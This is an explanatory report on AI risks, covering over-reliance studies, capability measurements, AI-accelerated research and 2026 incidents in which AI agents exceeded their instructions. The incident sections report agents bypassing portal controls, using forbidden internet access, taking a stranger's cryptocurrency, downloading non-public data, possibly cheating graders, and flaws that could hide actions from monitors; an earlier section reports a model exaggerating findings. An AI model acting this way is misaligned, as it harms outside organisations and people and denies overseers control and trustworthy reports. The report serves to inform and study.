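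Several security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would have let other defenders look for the same intruders and confirm the story. Critics also questioned how much was new, since the attackers relied mostly on widely available hacking tools. Anthropic reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so people had to check its work. The company also sells AI for cyber defence, so it could benefit commercially from a story about powerful AI attackers.

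These are good reasons to distrust the 80% to 90% figure, which nobody outside the company can check, but weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign took place, because a company gains little by inventing a case in which spies misused its product. In 2026, AISI's simulated attacks showed that newer models can take over a small, undefended network by themselves. This makes it easier to believe that AI can carry out attacks with little human help, regardless of what Claude did in September 2025.

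AI companies' threat reports show that certain kinds of misuse exist, but not how common they are. Each company sees only its own users, fails to catch some misuse and chooses which cases to publish. Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't appear in these reports.

Anthropic (2026) came slightly closer to a count by letting three outside research groups study Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic published most of the resulting categories that described prohibited uses, but altered or removed those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study. That figure isn't a rate of misuse, because it leaves out the violations that Anthropic did publish. The samples also covered only people on free and individual paid plans, excluding business teams and everyone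 who connects their own software to Claude, which would be a well-suited method for large-scale fraud.

### Doctors who work without AI again

People who rely too much on AI rarely complain about it, so researchers have to look for the harm in records kept for other reasons. Budzyń and colleagues did this in a 2025 study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The researchers examined whether doctors' detection rates without AI changed after they had got used to this help.

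*Augmentation or erosion* compares examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI system. Before the introduction, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

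A drop of that size matters to patients because doctors normally remove adenomas before they become dangerous. If the patients in both periods were alike, doctors missed an adenoma in about six of every hundred patients in the second period that they would have found in the first.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the season or the mix of patients, could have affected the result. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and examinations, but they could not adjust for what the hospitals had not recorded. There was also no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so the researchers could not see what would have happened without it.

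A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It covered 5,013 examinations by 13 endoscopists between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

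| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their rate was still higher afterwards than before, but not once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors in the Norwegian data, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian data are therefore hard to reconcile with a decline as steep as the Polish one, but they are compatible with a smaller decline.

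The two studies differ in ways that might explain the disagreement. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which are presumably the easiest to miss, so doctors could have become worse at spotting those without affecting the results. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid little attention to it and so kept their own habits. The Polish doctors did their later unaided examinations while their centres still routinely used AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had the system.

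Neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and Pedersen and colleagues' results depend on a few people. Three of their seven inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. But they planned their comparison in advance, and their trial covered more than three times as many examinations as the Polish study. Together, the two studies make lost skill a serious possibility in this job but do not establish it, so headlines in 2025 that AI was making doctors worse overstated the evidence.

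### Office workers and lawyers

Most office work has no measure like a detection rate, so researchers often have to ask people how they work. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks they had done with it. The more they trusted AI to do a task, the less critical thinking they reported, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many said their effort had moved from finding information and writing to checking and adapting what the AI produced.

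The survey can't show that AI weakens people's thinking, though it is often cited as evidence that it does. People may trust AI most with simple tasks, such as a polite reply to an invitation, that never needed much thought. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of how hard they had thought, and nobody checked the finished work for mistakes. Such reports can be wrong, as when METR's developers believed that AI had made them faster although it had slowed them down. The survey does support the narrower claim that people check less when they trust AI more, so misplaced trust would probably let errors through.

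In court, people check the cases that a brief cites. In 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a list of court decisions about AI-invented material, which had well over 500 entries by the end of 2025. Many of the people responsible were representing themselves and had no training in looking up cases.

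Court filings that cite cases invented by AI are some of the clearest recorded examples of over-reliance. The person filing could have found the error in minutes by searching for the case, but trusted the machine instead. These errors are also easy to record, because the other side's lawyers have a strong reason to look up each citation and a judge then writes down what happened. An invented source in a company's market analysis or a student's essay is just as false, but it may never be read by anyone with a reason to check it.

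### People who hand over their judgement

Chat logs show how people use AI without relying on their own accounts of it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their own values. The lead authors worked for Anthropic.

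To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a severe case of handing over decisions, a user might let Claude write every message to a romantic partner, choose the emojis and decide how many hours to wait before sending it. The team also looked for signs that harm had already occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message because "it wasn't me".

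The severe-case rates below come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the research, and the last column comes from the paper.

| What the conversation could do | Severe cases | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Replace the user's moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Take over personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

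(The last column also covers moderate cases, which is why signs of harm can be more frequent than severe cases.)

The averages combine subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of these harms, as did about 5% of those on health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

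Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. That is likely, but errors by the rating model could also make the counts too high. The team reports that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's. That test is lenient on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Severe cases of distorted belief are so rare that one ordinary conversation wrongly rated severe in every 2,600 would account for half of them.

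Users rated the flagged conversations more positively than usual. In the previous section's experiments, people likewise preferred a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel. Between late 2024 and late 2025, flagged conversations became more common among those that users rated. The team doesn't know why, but users may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

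This study leaves out much over-reliance. The authors chose not to count a lost skill as disempowerment unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. They also examined each conversation separately, so if a programmer asked Claude for the same simple function every day for a year, each conversation would look like ordinary work.

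A Stanford laboratory, one of the outside groups that Anthropic gave access to its data, studied ordinary work in about 250,000 conversations. In more than half, people gave Claude a consequential task, meaning one that affects others or is hard to undo, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. People still set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted Claude's output before using it.

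That is mildly reassuring, but people can direct the work without checking it, and the Stanford group found that they differ in how well they understand what Claude produces. A tenant who tells Claude exactly what kind of letter to write to a landlord may still be unable to tell whether the law it cites exists. Claude did the classifying here too. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations.

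### Why the news records fraud better than lost skill

A news report of a fraud can give the victim, the date and the sum of money. If an endoscopist gradually becomes worse at finding adenomas and misses one, neither doctor nor patient is likely to connect a cancer that appears years later with a piece of software. Rao and colleagues say that slow, systemic harms in general reach the news less often because they take longer to appear and are harder to trace. They therefore regard researchers' greater attention to over-reliance as forward-looking. That may be too generous, since a harm that leaves no trace is also hard to tell from one that doesn't exist. But because these harms are hard to trace, a low count of recorded cases is weak evidence that the problem is small.

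Journalists also miss most fraud. The incident database contained roughly 190 cases of malicious use from all years up to January 2025, while the FBI received more than 22,000 AI-related complaints in 2025 alone. Some of the database cases had many victims, but the difference is still very large. The database's ratio of 22% to 2% would reflect how common the two problems are only if journalists missed fraud and over-reliance to the same degree. They almost certainly miss a larger share of over-reliance, because fraud victims at least know that something has happened to them.

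The incident database could be missing many cases of over-reliance, judging by the rates that Sharma and colleagues measured in chat logs. They assume, for illustration, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the measured rates, about 18,000 of those would show signs that a person had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice. The database had about 17 cases of over-reliance or lost agency in total. Most of the 18,000 might be no worse than an awkward text message, and few would deserve a newspaper article. Still, the records are much stronger evidence that misuse is common than that over-reliance is rare.

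Professions that already measure their own performance could keep better records of over-reliance. The Norwegian researchers took their data from Gastronet, a national registry in which endoscopists routinely record what they find. If endoscopists also recorded whether they had used AI, such a registry could show a loss of skill within a year or two. Lawyers, managers and programmers have no comparable registry, and most people who now ask a chatbot for advice don't belong to a profession that could set one up.

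## Tests and incidents in which systems outperform people or exceed their instructions

In January 2025 the AI Incident Database contained hardly any cases of AI systems pursuing their own goals. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Over the same period, AI systems also became able to do much longer tasks.

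Surveys about "advanced AI" often group systems that exceed their instructions with systems that outperform people. Exceeding instructions is a matter of control rather than ability, since even an agent with little skill can do something its user has forbidden. Ability matters for control mainly because a more capable system can get further before somebody stops it.

### How long a task AI systems can finish

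*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of ability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks and calculates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. If a model completes nearly all tasks that take a person ten minutes, half of those that take two hours and hardly any that take ten hours, its horizon is two hours, even if the model finishes the two-hour tasks in five minutes.

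In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in a test, its horizon is long, but the test cannot measure it precisely.

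The trend probably doesn't come from a lucky choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and the results generally stayed within the earlier confidence intervals. But METR acknowledges in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research. A horizon of 16 hours is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would negotiate a contract or run a hospital ward.

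On 20 November 2026, METR published an update that included longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main result from The Information, which is that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is plausible, since 16 hours in spring would grow to about 40 by autumn at close to that rate.

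METR measures a task's length by how long it took people who finished it, and a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon. Even a horizon of a week therefore doesn't mean that a model outperforms people. An employer might still prefer the model because it is cheaper and can try again, but only if somebody can tell which attempts succeeded.

### Where AI beats people and where it doesn't

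ARC-AGI-3 compares people and models directly by testing how efficiently each learns to solve unfamiliar, abstract environments. GPT-6 Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software that rival developers cannot use, but 62.7% with the neutral software that allows fair comparison between models. The efficiency result probably comes from the first setup, because a model that scored 62.7% would be very unlikely to have beaten people almost everywhere. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, emphasises that its closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

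In METR's November update, models did much worse on the tasks requiring judgement. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects this to how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was right.

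Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do at work. He says benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messier. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's own research grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

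Four months is a short period, and such records depend partly on which tasks employees hand over. If employees keep the longest projects for themselves out of habit, the data will understate what the models could do. But METR's own results on judgement support Naam's main point. AI now beats skilled people at some well-defined tasks, including persuasion in a text chat, while the machines AI Impacts asks about would have to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

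### Whether AI speeds up AI research

AI could take over the work of AI research. If better models help build still better ones, progress could accelerate until people have little time to check each new system. Most respondents to the Cybernews poll considered this kind of self-improving AI at least somewhat plausible as a major risk.

In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

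METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides newer evidence. METR's team had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarise how much the result depends on the method:

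| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier published figure, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |

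METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the increase to AI. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR's result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's August statement, which concerned only AI's contribution, but the ranges are wide enough that AI alone may well have doubled the pace by October.

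Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A programmer who writes code in a tenth of the time may still wait days for an experiment to finish. METR's earlier trial with software developers also showed that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all.

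Outsiders can't check much of METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make checking harder but says the details could help other developers speed up (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in protecting its trade secrets. METR adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

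A faster pace also doesn't prove that progress will keep accelerating. "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", by Cunningham and eight co-authors, uses simple models to examine how AI may accelerate AI research, as METR (2026) explains. Much depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. If the next equally large improvement requires 1.5 times as much research, it takes three quarters as long as the previous one, and if that pattern continues, the one after takes even less time. If it requires three times as much research, it takes 50% longer than the previous one, and the acceleration ends even though AI is helping.

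METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but isn't confident because its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi goes further, saying a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That would require AI to do the judgement-heavy parts of research, where METR's tests found it weak. People still direct the work at Anthropic and use AI mostly as an assistant, though METR sees some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

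In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Agents that reached outside systems

The most serious known incident began in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI that involved roughly 700 agents. Between 8 and 13 July 2026, agents from the test attacked Hugging Face without being told to and ran code on 41 server processes in its live systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

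Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI therefore remains the main source on the weeks before the attack.

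An OpenAI agent also bypassed controls on the Australian Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files, though apparently no patient records (The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026)). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, confirmed that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) adds that readers never saw these edits, but the agents also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May.

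In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents from June and rated two of them critical (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* gives the details. In one critical case, an agent assigned to find public information entered an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. In the other, a model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. Another model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on something it needed for its task.

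OpenAI's public list then contained 19 incidents, but without the total number of runs, that count doesn't show how often agents behave this way. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in an AISI study took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about one in twelve. That rate may not hold in everyday use, where people give agents different tasks and permissions.

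### Unwanted goals, faulty tests and careless oversight

Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their own incidents to misconfigured tests that had left models connected to the internet. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm, Irregular, mistakenly gave a model internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems and changed them. If a model instructed to attack a target in a hacking test mistakes a real company for part of the exercise, it is doing roughly what the testers asked, but to the wrong target. Such a case is mainly evidence of a faulty test, although a safer model would have checked whether the target was real.

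This explanation doesn't fit several of OpenAI's cases, in which agents worked around restrictions. One agent knew it was not allowed to use the web, but connected anyway and continued after finishing its task. The model that used the stranger's wallet first considered in its written reasoning whether it had permission, then argued that somebody would probably steal the money anyway. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to the causes of a model's behaviour, but here it makes simple ignorance of the limits unlikely.

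The unwanted goal seems to have been to succeed at the task by any available means. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Fortune reported that it was looking for test answers. OpenAI likewise describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. An agent can act this way without hostility to people or a lasting plan, but Hugging Face still had to deal with a break-in.

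Yoshua Bengio suspects that training taught the agents to behave this way. If the program that scores a model's work fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. The hospital-bed case gives this some support, because another AI model scored the answers, marked some of them correct and didn't consistently flag the unauthorised access. If Bengio is right, careless oversight helped create the unwanted goal as well as failing to stop it. Outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to test his hypothesis.

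OpenAI has admitted several failures of oversight. Its technical report dates the behaviour to May, more than two months before the breach, and treats the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security (CyberScoop's *OpenAI*). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. OpenAI discovered three of the four June incidents only in August or September. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) puts the review at roughly 50 petabytes of data, so more cases may well emerge.

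The task also mattered. According to Inc. Russia, the model in the Hugging Face case had an almost impossible assignment, and OpenAI blamed an unusual combination of test conditions, great persistence and interaction between agents. After the incident, OpenAI built a test with difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but because the test came after the incident, OpenAI may have trained Astra to avoid exactly this mistake. OpenAI later abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, Live Science reports.

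### Pauses in training

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice. In August it halted frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again in September, after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead connects the September pause to agents' unexpected activity on government websites. Both incidents could have contributed.

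OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, and barred the models from the internet. In the meantime, it had set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and that the company repaired the flaws. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

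METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that an earlier review had found several more vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The pauses slowed OpenAI but did not stop it for long. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

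### How close the incidents came to a loss of control

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI replied that most cases were low-level and had limited effects, and that California was blaming one company for a problem all leading laboratories share (韓, in *OpenAI被指隱瞞80宗事故 遭加州控告漠視公眾安全*).

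Bonta's term, "loss of control", only partly fits these incidents if it means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. For several days in July, OpenAI's staff were not directing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But no attempt to stop the agents had failed, and staff later shut down whole training programmes when they chose to. The incidents show that people can temporarily lose control of a system because they don't notice what it is doing, which is less frightening than being unable to switch it off.

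National-security practitioners gave a median 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their survey closed one day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. By then, this had already happened under a loose definition of "outside human control", though it still hasn't under a strict one. Researchers will need to specify which definition they mean in future surveys.

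No published account describes harm close to the scale of the catastrophes covered by the Delphi study and AI Impacts. The 2026 incidents involved stolen data, altered systems and possibly an outage, and the affected organisations could repair most of the damage. These incidents make the first steps towards a larger accident more plausible, but they can't show how likely the remaining steps are.

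These cases are more informative about instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems will pursue money, access and other useful means, which many researchers had doubted. The agents took internet access, other people's data and a stranger's money because these helped with their tasks, and one kept its access to a system even after somebody had reversed its changes. This matches the prediction on a small scale, but nobody has shown that the agents sought power beyond what a task required or resisted a shutdown.

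OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect such behaviour. Apollo can study only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material for security or commercial reasons.

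## Arguments over which risks should come first

AI-assisted fraud cost its victims hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, while the agents that broke out of tests in 2026 did mostly repairable damage. These records aren't enough to decide which problem a government or laboratory should work on first, because that also depends on what might happen next and what the work would achieve. The specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranked over-reliance much higher among their concerns than they did by severity, so they evidently considered more than the size of the harm.

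### Probability multiplied by size

A simple way to compare a likely harm with an unlikely disaster is to multiply each one's probability by its size. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the example of a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations. If each error costs $500,000 in liability claims, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI-assisted fraud has a 90% chance of causing society 10 units of harm, and a loss of control has a 2% chance of causing 1,000. The expected harm is 9 units from fraud (0.9 × 10) and 20 from a loss of control (0.02 × 1,000). Loss of control would therefore come first, although it would probably never happen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that a very severe but improbable event can be as worrying as a likely one, though people tend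 to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic.

Fraud ranks above loss of control if the probability of losing control is below 0.9%, and estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. In the 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%, which would give an expected loss of 3.8 units and rank fraud first. The AI experts' estimate of 3% would give 30 units and rank loss of control far ahead.

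### What the sum leaves out

A bank can compensate fraud victims and tighten its checks after the first losses, but people who permanently lost control of AI could not try again. Waiting for evidence is therefore more dangerous with loss of control than with fraud. Present harms can also be irreversible for the victim, as when a doctor misses a cancer, but other doctors can still learn from the mistake.

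The sum also leaves out tractability, meaning how much an effort would reduce the harm. Suppose a million dollars spent on bank checks would cut the expected loss from fraud by a third, saving 3 units. The same amount spent on control research might lower the probability of disaster from 2% to 1.9%, saving 1 unit. The money should then go to the bank checks, even though the expected loss from losing control of AI is more than twice as large. In practice, banks can count the frauds they prevent, but nobody can observe a fall in the probability of disaster from 2% to 1.9%.

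Additional work usually achieves more on a problem few people have tried to solve. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are on safety. They ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Neglect alone does not justify this spending, however, and they concede that technical work may not solve the problems in time.

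Finally, adding up harm hides who suffers it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy parties in the global North for trying to minimise future suffering while ignoring actual suffering elsewhere, and mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya. In the UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, a large majority of researchers worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others. Unequal harm is a good reason to give present victims extra weight, but an AI catastrophe would also be unfair, since most of the people it hurt would have had no say in building the system.

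### The case for putting familiar harms first

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect organisations to adopt it slowly and people to stay in control of it. If so, they write, inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and a weaker free press matter far more than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Some of these harms are still mostly in the future, so they argue more for putting familiar kinds of harm first than for putting present harms first.

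Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that its true probability is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements settled the question. They also reject calculations like the one above. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. The size of the loss also depends on moral values. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born might call extinction an infinite loss, and then even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would outweigh all other harms.

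Narayanan and Kapoor argue that priorities matter because some defences against one danger make another worse. To keep a superintelligent system under control, governments might want only a few closely watched companies to have powerful AI. That would concentrate power, a familiar harm. Releasing models openly would spread power and help defenders, but could make an uncontrollable system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that compromise on such measures will work. They favour resilience, the capacity to limit and recover from harm whatever its cause.

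The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between speculative and ordinary risks. They treat nuclear war as an ordinary risk, yet two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. The reply also notes that in early March 2020, some commentators thought a coronavirus pandemic wasn't worth worrying about because predicting one required too many unproven assumptions.

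One warning that came true doesn't show how often such warnings do, and the AI Futures writers themselves mention a false alarm, the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. Their logical argument is stronger: being unsure whether a risk is zero is no reason to treat it as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite treat it that way, since they support early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which would help whether or not the danger is real. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether an uncertain danger justifies restricting who may build or release powerful AI.

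Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the later 2026 donation experiment, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did. This counts against the prediction, although donating at most £1 is a small sacrifice.

They also argued that a system that takes instructions too literally would fail early tests, and that its makers would shut it down and redesign it before giving it important work. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this argument, because it happened during a test and OpenAI later paused training. But the test harmed an outside company, and OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks.

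In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted the argument that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thought its unpredictable new abilities made its dangers abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They agree that misuse is a real danger and that attackers needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI. But they say restricting the best models gains only a few months before openly available models catch up, which is consistent with AISI's estimate of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

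Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have so far done little to build resilience, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. This weakens their case, since schools and hospitals can't rely on defences that nobody has built. But restrictions aren't sufficient either, because a few months' delay helps only if somebody uses it to repair vulnerable systems.

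### The case for preparing early

Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. The world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that may be too slow for AI. They want governments to be able to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and, if necessary, halt it. To limit the harm from a false alarm, they propose rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows.

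The main difficulty is that preparing for a risk can itself do damage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if licensing leaves only a few companies with powerful models, a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Governments can also prepare for the wrong danger. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

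The AI Futures Project gives examples that favor early action, such as antibiotics. Doctors now struggle with resistant bacteria and wish that earlier generations had prescribed the drugs more carefully. Examples on either side don't show that early action is generally right or wrong, because that depends on the measure. Mandatory incident reports impose little burden and would be worth having even if the chance of catastrophe were well below 1%. A ban on open models would need stronger evidence, because many people would immediately lose a useful tool.

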